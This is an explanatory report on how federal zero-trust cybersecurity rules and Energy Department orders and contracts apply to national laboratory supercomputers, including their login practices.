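# Federal zero-trust rules and national laboratory supercomputers

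## What zero trust asks for and how a supercomputer works

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which being on the internal network does not by itself grant access. For each request, wherever it comes from, software checks the user's identity, the condition of the device and a written policy. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, told agencies to move to zero trust. One of them was the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers.

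Supercomputers depend on nearly the opposite arrangement. High-performance computing (HPC) means linking many computers to work on one problem, and once a job starts, thousands of them exchange data without checking one another. The laboratories therefore had to work out how far rules designed around office networks could apply to supercomputers. The answer also matters for AI, because developers train AI models on clusters of the same general design.

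### Zero trust in an office

Federal agencies take their definition from Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as SP 800-207. The older practice was to defend the edge of the network with firewalls and give anyone who logged in fairly broad access inside. An intruder who got past the edge could then move sideways from machine to machine. Rose and colleagues start instead from the assumption that an attacker is already inside, and set out seven tenets:

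1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs protection, and network location alone implies no trust.
3. Access lasts for one session, carries the least privilege the task needs, and does not extend to other resources.
4. Policy takes account of current facts, such as the user's identity, the state of the device, recent behavior and the time of day.
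5. The organization monitors the security of every device it owns or deals with.
6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorization (may they do this?) come before access, and checks continue during the session.
7. The organization gathers as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the policy.

In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. For example, when an accountant opens the payroll system from an office laptop, a gateway in front of the payroll server acts as the enforcement point. It holds the connection and forwards the request to the decision point, which checks her smart card login, whether the laptop has its security patches, and whether her job involves payroll. If these checks pass, the decision point issues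 a credential for that session and the gateway lets her through. To open the personnel files on the next server, she must make a separate request. If monitoring software detects an infection on the laptop an hour later, the decision point can revoke its approval and the gateway cuts the connection.

Rose and colleagues call the space beyond the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone has passed the checkpoint and nobody is checked again. An enforcement point can't control traffic that has already passed it, so designers aim to put it close to the resource and keep the zone behind it small.

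Rose and colleagues present the tenets as ideals that an organization may not fully achieve, and they expect most organizations to combine zero trust with perimeter defense. They wrote for civilian, unclassified systems, which leaves out much of federal supercomputing.

### The 2022 memorandum

The push for zero trust across the government began with Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, in which President Biden told agencies to draw up plans for it. OMB followed on January 26, 2022 with memorandum M-22-09, signed by its acting director, Shalanda Young. Young (2022), in *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles*, gave agencies 60 days to submit a fuller plan and until the end of fiscal year 2024, that is September 30, 2024, to reach specific goals. The goals follow the five areas, or pillars, of a maturity model from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security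 Agency (CISA):

- **Identity:** staff use accounts that the agency manages, with phishing-resistant authentication, a login method such as a smart card or security key that reveals nothing reusable to a fake site.
- **Devices:** the agency keeps a complete inventory of its devices and can prevent, detect and respond to incidents on them.
- **Networks:** the agency encrypts web traffic and address lookups inside its own network, and starts dividing that network into isolated parts.
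- **Applications:** the agency treats every application as if it were on the open internet, tests it hard and welcomes outsiders' reports of flaws.
- **Data:** the agency works toward protections based on how sensitive its data are, monitors access to sensitive data and keeps logs across the organization.

These goals were starting points, meant to bring agencies to a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity", according to the web edition of the memorandum, OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022). But the principle behind them was much stricter. Agencies were to treat users connecting from an internal network as no less risky than those connecting from the public internet. Young acknowledged that distrusting every network might conflict with how some agencies secured their systems.

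The deadline has passed, and OMB's list of memoranda from January 2025 to late June 2026 contains none titled as a replacement. An audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully addressed selected guidance in their zero-trust plans as of August 2026. GAO made one recommendation to the Energy Department, which was to finish identifying the actors in its computing environment. Because GAO assessed plans, FedScoop's headline, *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026), goes further than the audit. An agency could pass with much of the work still undone, and the result for Energy concerns the department's plan, not the security of any particular supercomputer.

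### One job, four zones

NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. It is a conceptual guide and contains no checklist of requirements. Builders outside the federal government use it too. NIST reports that Amazon's cloud business refers customers to it and that Isambard-AI, a British AI supercomputer, followed its recommendations.

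An oceanographer might want to run a climate model on 2,000 compute nodes, each a separate computer. She connects over the internet to a login node, a shared server in the access zone, where she proves her identity and then edits and compiles her program. Her input data arrive through a separate data transfer node. Sites often avoid putting a conventional firewall in front of that node because firewalls can slow large transfers.

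She then types a command that sends her job to the scheduler, the software that queues users' jobs and assigns them to compute nodes. The scheduler runs in the management zone, alongside the servers that configure the nodes, hold account information and collect logs. She does not need to log in to this zone, but administrators do, and they pass through extra controls to reach it.

When enough nodes in the computing zone come free, the scheduler starts her program on them. Each node holds one patch of ocean, and at every time step it sends the values at the patch's edges to the nodes that hold the neighboring patches. These messages travel over a specialized network such as InfiniBand or Slingshot. Many use remote direct memory access, in which one node reads or writes another node's memory directly.

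During the run, the nodes read input and save results on a parallel file system in the data storage zone. The file system is a cluster of storage servers that together can move up to terabytes of data per second, and every node in the job can access the same files. Afterward, the oceanographer collects her results through the access zone.

Guo and colleagues assign different threats to each zone:

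| Zone | Part in the job | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login, compiling, data transfer | Denial of service, password guessing, session hijacking and interception from outside; malicious downloads; users who can see one another's commands or use one another's open ports |
| Management | Queueing, node configuration, logs | Takeover of the scheduler or other privileged software, which can give an attacker wider privileges; attempts by malicious users to log in |
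| Computing | Running the program, passing messages | Leaks between users who share the nodes; misconfiguration; faulty user code; jobs unrelated to the machine's mission; new, fast hardware that is hard to monitor |
| Data storage | Reading input, saving results | Deletion, corruption or falsification of data; mishandling by legitimate users; leaks through file names and other metadata; disk failure without a backup |

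Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. Its nodes work much like ordinary servers, so ordinary security tools can protect them, and the goals of M-22-09 fit the zone reasonably well. Those goals are harder to apply to the zones behind it.

### Trust that nobody rechecks

In the terms of SP 800-207, the login node acts as an enforcement point, and much of the supercomputer behind it is one large implicit trust zone. The oceanographer proves who she is once. Her job may sit in the queue overnight, and when it starts, the scheduler launches programs in her name on 2,000 machines without verifying again that the request is hers.

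The same trust extends to the file system. Guo and colleagues explain that on most HPC systems, the storage servers rely on each node's operating system to control which programs can access the files that the node has mounted, meaning connected as if they were on a local disk. A rogue computer that mounted the file system would have complete control over all its data.

Administrator rights can spread in a similar way. The account with full control of a Linux machine is called "root", and Guo and colleagues warn that root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the HPC zones, depending on how the site has configured them. An intruder who steals one researcher's login therefore needs only a flaw that makes him root on one compute node to control the software that was supposed to keep him out of other projects' files.

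Messages sent by direct memory access can bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, along with the protections the kernel provides.

A single check when a job is submitted seems to satisfy zero trust for messages within that job, where every process belongs to the same user and has the same rights. Rose and colleagues describe granting access by the session, and they accept that the check may have happened only "sometime recently". The job could count as the session and the block of 2,000 nodes as the resource. A single check is not enough for the file system or for root, because other people's projects also depend on them, and a break-in on one job's nodes can reach data that nobody gave that job permission to see. It also fits poorly with the demand for continued checks during a session when a job runs for many hours.

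Supercomputer sites do build internal barriers. Guo and colleagues recommend separate physical networks for management and computation, which limit how far an intruder can get. They also recommend cleaning nodes between jobs, for instance by resetting the graphics processors or rebooting, to limit what one user's job leaves behind for the next. But a separate network is still a perimeter, though a smaller one, and it does not authenticate traffic between its nodes.

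### Speed, scale and users' own code

Designers accepted this arrangement mainly for speed. The nodes can act as one supercomputer only if large amounts of data move between them with very little delay. In a program like the ocean model, each node waits for its neighbors at every step, so a check that delays one message can delay the entire run. Most sites also put their resources into performance ahead of security tools, and a spare machine usually costs too much. Guo and colleagues add that users may value security only if it does not noticeably slow their research.

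A supercomputer's size also makes it harder to scan for malware. A large system can have tens of thousands of nodes and many petabytes of storage, but most scanners are designed for a single computer. They are too slow for storage on this scale, and running them can slow the jobs in progress.

The third reason, particular to research, is that supercomputer users write their own programs or modify someone else's, and recompile them regularly to suit the hardware. Office workers mostly run programs that the IT department has installed. A large part of a supercomputer's purpose is to run code that its operators have never seen. Much of that code also depends on other people's code. Guo and colleagues mention one data-mining package with 150 software dependencies. They also report that users generally give finding and fixing slowdowns priority over cataloging security flaws.

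Some operators have tightened security where they can do so without changing how jobs run. Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing* describes how the supercomputing center at MIT Lincoln Laboratory eliminated direct root access. Its engineers now use the sudo command, which grants root privileges and records who used them. Dark Reading calls this a zero-trust approach. It addresses who is using the system but doesn't change the traffic between compute nodes. Practitioners still regard the larger problem as open. *Zero Trust in HPC Centers*, by Indiviglio, Bewtra and Lee for a session at the SC25 supercomputing conference in November 2025, described fitting zero trust into traditional supercomputing as a "critical challenge".

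### Three kinds of federal machine

The federal supercomputers at issue fall into three groups. Open-science systems, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, serve researchers from universities, companies and government, many of whom log in remotely. The weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore) simulate nuclear weapons on classified systems that only people with security clearances may use. The Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP) supplies supercomputers to the department's scientists and engineers.

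Staff from Oak Ridge, Los Alamos, Sandia and HPCMP helped write SP 800-223, and its four zones reflect features that most HPC systems share. A closed network keeps most outsiders away from a weapons supercomputer, but it gives much less protection against an insider or a flaw in one node that exposes the others.

Zero-trust rules differ across the federal government more than the architecture does. M-22-09 is a strategy for civilian agencies, and NIST's guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems approve. The Defense Department has its own zero-trust reference architecture. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues) drafts a version of the standard federal security controls for supercomputers. Its contributors include staff from the open-science and weapons laboratories and from HPCMP.

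## How the rules bind a laboratory and how they can be relaxed

M-22-09 binds the Energy Department, but not the companies and universities that run its national laboratories. The department owns the supercomputers, while a management and operating contractor, such as the University of California at Berkeley Lab, hires the staff and does the work. OMB's zero-trust goals become a duty at a laboratory only after passing through several hands:

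1. OMB sets goals for federal agencies in its memorandum.
2. The department writes them into an internal order, DOE Order 205.1D.
3. An attachment to the order, the Contractor Requirements Document, sets out the contractors' share.
4. A federal contracting officer adds the order to the laboratory's contract.
5. The contractor writes a cybersecurity plan for the site.
6. An authorizing official, the federal employee who accepts a system's remaining risk, permits the supercomputer to operate.

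At each step, someone can narrow or delay the goals, so a contractor's final obligations are less strict, and depend more on local judgment, than the text of the order suggests.

### DOE Order 205.1D

The Department of Energy (2024) approved Order 205.1D, *Department of Energy Cybersecurity Program*, on April 30, 2024, five months before OMB's deadline. It replaced a version that was dated February 3, 2022, eight days after M-22-09. Much of the new order repeats the memorandum's goals, such as encrypting web traffic and testing applications. The order refers readers to M-22-09 for decisions about which users may reach which resources.

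The order also describes an end state for the department's whole architecture, in which "every distinct application is run inside of its own perimeter" or forms a perimeter itself. Zero-trust principles apply to systems on the department's own premises as well as in the cloud, so they cover a supercomputer in a laboratory's machine room. But the architecture only has to "move towards" the end state, and the order sets no deadline for reaching it.

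The requirement for a separate perimeter around every application is unclear for supercomputers. The order has no special rules for HPC, and the surrounding requirements deal with web addresses, browsers and cloud services. If "application" means a user's program, the perimeter could go around the nodes that the scheduler assigns to one job. The 2,000 nodes of an ocean model could then still exchange data freely, while other jobs would have to be kept out. If "application" means each service that the machine depends on, the scheduler and the parallel file system would both need perimeters, and the file system would be hard to isolate because every node in a job mounts it. If the entire supercomputer counts as one application, a firewall around it would nearly satisfy the wording, and very little would change inside.

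The order leaves that choice to a set of plans. The department's chief information security officer maintains one for the whole department, and each departmental element must have its own cybersecurity plan or adopt another element's. A departmental element is a major office such as the Office of Science, which oversees Berkeley Lab, or the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories. Its cybersecurity plan must cover zero trust through an implementation plan, which the element updates every year. The implementation plan must follow a guide from the department's chief information officer, *Improving Cybersecurity: Guide to Implement Zero Trust Architecture*.

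The order requires each element to update its plan every year but does not specify how far the element must have progressed by a given year. An element could therefore meet this part of the order with a current and accurate plan that shows slow progress on its supercomputers. Elements do, however, have to collect performance metrics and track known weaknesses until they fix them.

### What the contractor has to do

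Contractors take on only part of the order. Their general duties are in the Contractor Requirements Document, which is three pages long, compared with 38 for the body of the order. Its only line on zero trust requires the contractor to "establish and maintain a zero-trust architecture (ZTA) plan" that aligns with the department's enterprise and network. The document does not mention a perimeter for every application or a yearly update of the plan.

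Taken alone, that line would let a laboratory comply by writing a plan. The stricter demands can still apply, because the contractor must also follow the cybersecurity plans of the department and of its departmental element. It must adopt federal initiatives where those plans require them, or where the contracting officer directs it to and they are "mission appropriate". If the Office of Science's plan required a separate perimeter for each supercomputer job, its laboratories would have to respond, but they would have much less to do on those machines if the plan applied the goal only to business systems. The requirements for a given machine therefore depend largely on a document two levels below OMB's memorandum.

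The Department of Energy seems to have recognized this dependence. A contractor can normally assess what a new order would cost it before the order enters its contract. Order 205.1D requires the departmental element's plan to be in place before the contractor requests that assessment, because without the plan the contractor can't tell what it is agreeing to.

The contractor document requires laboratories to follow applicable OMB memoranda and NIST publications, but new or changed ones must go through the departmental element or contracting officer and the contractor's assurance process "before compliance is mandated". A new NIST guideline on supercomputers would therefore not bind a laboratory as soon as NIST published it.

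The contractor must also pass its duties on to subcontractors as far as its own compliance requires, and write security requirements into its purchases of computer systems. For a supercomputer, the purchasing duty may matter more than the zero-trust plan, because a laboratory buys the network, scheduler and storage as parts of one system, and it is much easier to ask the vendor for internal checks before the purchase than to add them to a running machine.

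### How the order enters a contract

The Energy Department's acquisition regulation, in *970.0470-2 Contract clause*, requires contracting officers to include a standard clause on laws and directives in management and operating contracts. The clause refers to an attached list, often called List B, of the departmental orders that the contractor must obey. The clause does not require the contractor to follow Order 205.1D until that order is on the list.

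The contracting officer can change the list without the contractor's agreement, although the clause gives the contractor the right to be heard about a change. PNNL's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2026) shows how quickly this can happen. The Battelle Memorial Institute runs PNNL, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, for the department. On August 13, 2026, the contracting officer emailed Battelle about changes to its list. Battelle had five business days to assess the effects, and the new list entered the contract on August 20.

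Order 205.1D took much longer to enter the laboratories' contracts. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, has had it in its current contract since the award. Fermilab's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* gives October 1, 2024 as the start of that contract's term, one day after OMB's deadline. The order entered PNNL's contract on March 13, 2025, and the University of California's *DOE Directives/List B* gives April 15, 2025 as its effective date at Berkeley Lab. PNNL and Berkeley Lab thus took on the order more than five months after the deadline.

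Berkeley Lab's contract shows that the laboratory has moved to the new order, 205.1D. In an earlier version of the contract's list, the University of California entered 205.1D without a date, and a later modification added one. The laboratory's web page about its computing obligations still shows the older order, 205.1C, with an effective date of May 17, 2022. But the page carries a notice that it is not the record copy, and the link beside the entry already reads "205.1D Implementation".

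This delay is possible because, under 205.1D, contractor requirements already in a contract stay in force until someone modifies the contract, even if the department has cancelled the order they came from. Berkeley Lab therefore remained under 205.1C for almost a year after the department had replaced that order. The dates mean that nobody could have held Berkeley Lab or PNNL to the new contractor document when OMB's deadline passed. They don't show when the practical work began, since a laboratory may start before its contract requires it to.

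A contract list can also narrow or delay an order's requirements. The University of California's list has one column for the parts of each order that apply and another for an implementation schedule. Berkeley Lab has exclusions from several orders on physical security and transport, and it has until September 30, 2032 to fully implement a separate order on identity and access management. For 205.1D, the entries are "All" and "No", meaning that the entire contractor document applies and there is no plan to phase it in. Because that document by itself requires so little on zero trust, accepting all of it at once may not have been difficult.

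The contractor document requires laboratories to follow outside guidance "in accordance with" DOE Order 226.1, which covers the department's oversight of contractors. That order was removed from Fermilab's contract in August 2025, and it does not appear on the lists for PNNL or Berkeley Lab. Federal overseers may still work under it, but the three laboratories' contracts refer to an order they do not include for exactly how a new NIST publication becomes binding.

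### The 2026 revision of the department's orders

In August 2026 the Department of Energy revised many of the orders that govern its laboratories, under an initiative it had earlier called Project Velocity. In its announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department said the purpose was to free scientists from outdated and duplicative requirements, but the text did not list the orders. Berkeley Lab, in *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), reported about 58 revised or canceled directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's contract. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, in a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counted 46 revised and four canceled.

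The August contract revisions at PNNL and Fermilab left Order 205.1D unchanged. The contracting officer replaced PNNL's list in full on August 20, but the new list still has the 2024 version under its original contract date. Fermilab's contract changed in more than 30 places on August 18, but not in the entry for 205.1D. M-22-09 also appears to remain in effect, since OMB has listed no replacement. Even if OMB withdrew the memorandum, the order would presumably continue to bind these laboratories until the department removed it from their contracts.

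Order 205.1D did not change, but some related orders did. Fermilab's contract lost the order on controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, and several orders on physical security. It gained a new general order on safeguards and security. At both Fermilab and Berkeley Lab, the department also replaced the order on its independent oversight program. Order 205.1D relies on independent oversight by the Office of Enterprise Assessments, so the replacement could affect how inspectors check the cybersecurity program. Berkeley Lab describes the August changes as Phase I, and a later phase could still change 205.1D.

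Murray and Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that fund the department, asked its acting inspector general on November 20, 2026 to evaluate the initiative. They complained specifically about worker safety, injury reporting and the handling of disputes, not cybersecurity. But they also asked whether leaving more decisions to contractors and shortening reviews would weaken federal oversight. The same question applies to zero trust, which already depends heavily on decisions made at the site.

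### The site plan and the official who signs

The laboratory's contractor writes a cybersecurity plan consistent with its departmental element's guidance. It needs the authorizing official's authorization before a system starts running, and it must operate each system within processes that the official has approved. Site and federal managers agree on a risk profile that defines how much risk is acceptable. The contractor therefore helps set the standard for its own supercomputer but can't give the final approval.

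Under Department of Energy rules, only a federal employee may be an authorizing official. The official must complete training within 60 days of taking the position and every year afterward. The official answers to the head of the departmental element for keeping systems at an acceptable level of risk, and the department's chief information officer can take the role away from someone who violates its standards. The official also oversees the contractor's operations, and so has reason to care about the supercomputer's availability for research as well as its security.

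Under a new order, existing systems keep their authorization until it expires or a significant change in security requirements makes a new one necessary. The order does not specify whether its zero-trust provisions count as such a change for an older supercomputer. An official can also authorize a system on the condition that the contractor fixes certain problems, and give the contractor enough time to do so. Or the official can extend an expiring authorization by up to a year for a few listed reasons, including planning to dispose of the system and finishing an upgrade of major infrastructure. A laboratory could therefore run a supercomputer through its last year without a full new review, but it would still have to keep the security documents current.

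### Four kinds of relief

Four different reasons can explain why a supercomputer lacks a safeguard that a general rule seems to require. The official may have waived the requirement, the laboratory may have tailored it, the rule's wording may never have required the safeguard in this case, or the machine may fall under other rules. The table compares these reasons using an imaginary rule that laboratories must scan all stored files for malware, which is slow on a file system that holds many petabytes.

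| Relief | Who decides | What could happen to the scanning rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Authorizing official | The laboratory does not have to scan the parallel file system | An entry in the departmental element's repository of exceptions |
| Tailoring | Laboratory and authorizing official | The laboratory scans files as they arrive at the data transfer node instead | The changed control and the reason, in the system's security documents |
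| Softening words | Whoever drafts the rule, then whoever interprets it | The rule applies only "if technically feasible", and the laboratory judges that it is not | Possibly none |
| Outside the scope | Whoever designates the system | Another set of rules governs scanning on a classified machine | The department's inventory of national security systems |

Order 205.1D applies to every part of the department, but it lets an authorizing official release a particular system from a particular security control. Its section on who must comply lists "None" under "Exemptions", although the naval reactor program may apply equivalent rules of its own. The order also requires every site to document a process for waiving controls, including by "exemptions from requirements in its entirety". This process covers "information security controls", so it probably could not excuse a laboratory from having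 a zero-trust plan at all.

Departmental elements must manage a repository of the exceptions and exemptions that officials grant, but the Department of Energy does not require them to publish it. The public therefore has no routine way to learn how many supercomputers have them, which controls they cover or how long they last. There are good reasons not to disclose which safeguards a particular machine lacks. An annual count by type of control would reveal much less, but the order does not require one.

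A laboratory tailors a control by changing a standard requirement to fit the system and recording why. Sometimes it adds a compensating control, a different safeguard that the authorizing official accepts in place of the original. The order encourages tailoring. It directs sites to choose controls from NIST's general catalog, SP 800-53, based on a risk assessment, and one of its stated purposes is to let departmental elements tailor their security and to delegate risk management "to the lowest appropriate level".

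Tailoring a control, unlike waiving it, preserves its purpose. In the scanning example, a laboratory with a waiver has no malware check on its stored files. A laboratory that tailored the rule still checks files that come in from outside, though it would miss malware that a user compiled on the machine. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the technical details of the particular supercomputer, so someone who knows the machine can judge it better than someone drafting rules for the whole government. But an outsider can't easily tell a carefully tailored control from one that the laboratory has quietly weakened.

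Much of the flexibility in 205.1D comes from qualifiers in its wording. The Department of Energy requires encryption of data "if technically feasible" and "to the maximum extent possible", and logging of relevant events "as applicable". It calls for automatic tools against data theft "as technology becomes available". Other requirements have no such qualifiers, including those for phishing-resistant login on all networks and systems and security monitoring software on all endpoints. A laboratory whose compute nodes can't meet these requirements needs a waiver or a tailored control, or has to argue that a compute node is not an endpoint.

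Qualified wording is the hardest form of relief for outsiders to see. A laboratory that decides it is not feasible to encrypt the traffic between its nodes can report that it complies with the rule, without needing a waiver. Another laboratory with similar hardware might read "feasible" more strictly, encrypt the traffic and accept slower jobs, and it would also be compliant. The qualifier may well be necessary, since some machines could not meet an unqualified rule, but it means that a statement of compliance gives little information about which protections a supercomputer actually uses.

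These rules do not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes some unclassified systems. The Department of Energy places its classified systems in this category, including the weapons laboratories' classified supercomputers. National security systems follow the requirements of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets their security policy. Intelligence systems that handle the most sensitive sources must also follow rules from the intelligence community. The head of NNSA can also set separate policies for that agency unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves.

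Zero trust still applies to these machines. An attachment to 205.1D requires the departmental elements' plans for national security systems to include zero trust and cloud technology. If the department can't provide multifactor authentication or encryption for data on such a system, an exception is harder to get than on an open-science machine, because a presidential memorandum allows only the head of the agency to authorize it. The chief information officer must keep records of exceptions. The laboratory seeks exemptions from the committee's other requirements through the committee's own process. Breaches of the rules protecting nuclear weapons data and other classified information can also lead to civil penalties.

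Even on unclassified supercomputers, parts of the order apply only to some zones, and the other zones need no waiver. For example, the department runs a program that protects good-faith researchers from legal action when they report security flaws in systems that anyone can reach over the public internet. The program covers a login node with a public address but generally not the management, computing and storage zones behind it, so a researcher who probed the compute nodes would have no protection under it.

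### The HPC overlay

Without shared guidance, each laboratory has to work out how to tailor federal controls to a supercomputer, and each authorizing official has to judge the result. NIST's HPC overlay, SP 800-234, offers a common starting point. An overlay is a published set of adjustments to the standard controls for one class of system. NIST released a draft in May 2025 and the final version on May 4, 2026. Guo and colleagues describe the overlay's aim as "practical, performance-conscious security guidance".

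The final overlay, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), starts from NIST's moderate baseline. NIST sorts its controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much harm a breach would do. The moderate baseline, for serious but not catastrophic harm, contains nearly 290 controls. The overlay tailors 60 controls by adding guidance or discussion on how to apply them to HPC. Guo and colleagues thus judged that most of the baseline needs no special treatment for supercomputers. This makes sense because many controls cover matters such as staff training, contingency plans and building access, which differ little between a supercomputer and an office server.

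The 17 authors mostly come from organizations that run large computers. Six are from Energy Department laboratories, five of them from the weapons laboratories and one from Argonne, an open-science laboratory. Two work for HPCMP and two for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does defense research. The others are from NIST, NASA, two universities and the Ohio Supercomputer Center. People with this experience know which controls would stop a job from running. They also have to follow the rules they wrote, and an outside reviewer might have asked for stricter controls where security slows computing.

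Many weapons laboratory staff helped write the overlay, but it does not automatically govern the laboratories' classified machines, because national security systems use a separate method for choosing controls. An unclassified supercomputer whose data require the high baseline would also need controls beyond those in the overlay.

NIST offers the overlay for organizations to adopt and customize, and publishing it did not make it binding on the laboratories. Order 205.1D, which is two years older, does not require it. The overlay would also have to pass the contractor document's screening for new outside publications before a laboratory had to comply. A departmental element could write it into its cybersecurity plan, or an authorizing official could make it the expected starting point for approving a supercomputer.

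Even as voluntary guidance, the overlay could change how a laboratory justifies departures from standard controls to its authorizing official. A laboratory that departs from a control in the way the overlay describes can cite reasoning that NIST has published and that several other sites helped to write. To go further, it has to explain why its machine is different. If the department also recorded which of the 60 adjustments each site had adopted, it could compare its supercomputers control by control, which is difficult with separate site plans.

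## Logging in and staying logged in

Login rules fit a supercomputer better than most zero-trust requirements do, because every researcher enters through the access zone and proves their identity there. But the Energy Department's main computing centers still accept one-time codes, which OMB told agencies to stop using. The rules on staying logged in fit less well because a job can run for days, much longer than any sensible limit on a login session.

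### What the rules require

OMB requires phishing-resistant authentication for agency staff, contractors and partners. The application itself must verify the user's identity, so logging in to a virtual private network (VPN) at the network's edge is not enough. For routine access by these people, systems must stop supporting prompts that a user approves on a phone and one-time codes, whether sent by text message or phone call or generated by an app or token.

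One-time codes fail against an attacker who copies the login page. The victim types a password and a six-digit code into the fake page, and the attacker's software passes both to the real site before the code expires. OMB notes that such attacks can be fully automated and cheap to run at scale. A smart card or security key blocks these attacks by signing a challenge tied to the real site.

Agencies must consider at least one fact about the user's device alongside the user's identity. They should also be able to keep evaluating a session in progress, so that the system can ask for a new login or limit the user's access if the risk rises.

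In Order 205.1D, the Department of Energy repeats the ban on one-time codes and extends phishing-resistant login to all networks, applications, endpoints and systems. Everyone who logs on to the network must use a federal smart card, known as a PIV card, or another phishing-resistant credential at the highest of NIST's three assurance levels. The order adds two rules for people who connect from elsewhere:

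- A remote connection must log off automatically after 12 hours.
- Users may reach the department's resources only from approved government-furnished equipment or through another approved solution. The order's example is a virtual desktop, where the user's own computer only displays a desktop that runs on a machine under the department's control.

These rules reach a laboratory's contractor mainly through the cybersecurity plans that it has to follow.

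### SSH, scripts and outside scientists

Researchers usually reach a supercomputer through Secure Shell (SSH), a program that opens an encrypted connection to the login node and lets them type commands there. Most phishing-resistant products were built for web browsers, and an SSH window has no web page for a login prompt.

SSH has long had a login method that resists phishing. The user creates a pair of keys, gives the public one to the supercomputer and keeps the private one. At login, the private key signs data specific to that connection, so a fake server can't reuse the signature elsewhere. However, an ordinary private key is a file, and anyone who copies it can log in as its owner. One-time codes involve no key file, but an attacker can trick the user into typing the code. Security keys and smart cards avoid both problems because the private key never leaves the hardware. OpenSSH, the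 most widely used SSH software, has supported security keys since 2020.

The harder problems are practical. Many users of an open-science supercomputer work for universities or companies, and a large share have no federal card. They connect from their own laptops, often with old software. A laboratory that wanted all of them to use security keys would have to distribute the keys, replace lost ones and help people whose SSH program didn't support the keys. Some laboratories already mail code-generating tokens to their users, though, so distributing hardware can't be the only obstacle.

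Automated logins are harder to secure because nobody is there to touch a security key. A telescope, for example, may use a script to log in to a supercomputer and send it images every night. An AI agent that worked overnight for a researcher would have the same problem. Both need a credential that works without a person present, so a thief who stole it could also log in without a security key.

### The 2020 intrusions in Europe

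In May 2020, supercomputing centers in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and other countries took machines offline after finding intruders on them. Operators at the University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, to users on May 11 and replaced every user's password and SSH key before reopening it.

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing sites, described two sets of attacks on academic data centers. In both, the attackers moved from one site to the next with stolen SSH credentials. One group used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The team did not know what the other group wanted.

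Researchers often have accounts at several centers, and some leave a private key on one machine so they can connect from there to another. An intruder who takes over the first machine can copy the key, use it to log in at the next center, and repeat the process there. The login looks normal to the second center because the key is genuine. Phishing resistance would not stop an attacker who already had the key file. An expiry date would limit how long the key worked, and a device check might block a login from an unfamiliar computer.

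### How four laboratories handle logins

Four large computing centers at Energy Department laboratories publish login instructions: the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley Lab, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), and Livermore Computing. All four rely on one-time codes for SSH.

According to NERSC's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, users type their password followed by a six-digit code that an app generates every 30 seconds. OLCF's *Connecting* describes a small RSA SecurID device that displays a similar code, which users type after their own PIN. ALCF offers a phone app or a physical token, each of which uses a PIN to produce a one-time passcode. Livermore Computing's *Access Prerequisites* also specifies a PIN and an RSA token. A smaller center, at the National Laboratory of the Rockies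 (NLR) in Colorado, requires a password plus a six-digit code, according to NLR's *SSH Gateway Connection*.

The centers differ more in what happens after the first login. Oak Ridge is the strictest. It activates a new token only after the user returns a notarized form or verifies their identity another way, such as by video appointment. OLCF's *Best Practices 2024* (2024) rules out logging in with an SSH key or a password. The center has also disabled multiplexing, an SSH feature that opens new sessions over a connection the user has already authenticated, so each new connection needs a new code. The rules have exceptions for less sensitive use. The two-factor rule does not cover a training system called Ascent, and OLCF's *Authenticating* mentions "Open" accounts whose holders log in with a password.

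NERSC now issues short-lived SSH keys. It once let users log in with keys that never expired, but its *Using sshproxy* lists that method as no longer allowed. Users can run a program called sshproxy, enter their password and code once, and receive a key that works for 24 hours by default. Until the key expires, they can open any number of SSH connections without logging in again. NERSC individually reviews requests for longer-lasting keys for automated work.

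Livermore allows SSH keys without a password, but only for connections between its own machines. Users from Los Alamos and Sandia can log in with a ticket from Kerberos, a system in which a central server issues temporary proof of a user's identity. On most routes, they don't need a Livermore password or token because Livermore relies on the login at their own laboratory.

NERSC also accepts some logins from other institutions, an arrangement called federated identity. It announced to its users that it was extending this to people at most of the department's laboratories and planned to add other US institutions later. NERSC's *Federated Identity* explains that SSH cannot use the federated system directly. The sshproxy program therefore opens a browser window, where the user logs in with a home account, and then downloads an SSH key. If the home institution reports that it used multi-factor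 authentication, NERSC does not ask for its own code.

| Center | First SSH login | Later SSH connections | Does SSH login meet the literal rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | Password and one-time code, or a federated login | No further login for 24 hours with an sshproxy key | No, because it still accepts codes; a federated user with a phishing-resistant home login could avoid them |
| OLCF | PIN and one-time code | New code each time | No |
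| ALCF | One-time passcode, with a PIN | Passcode at login | No |
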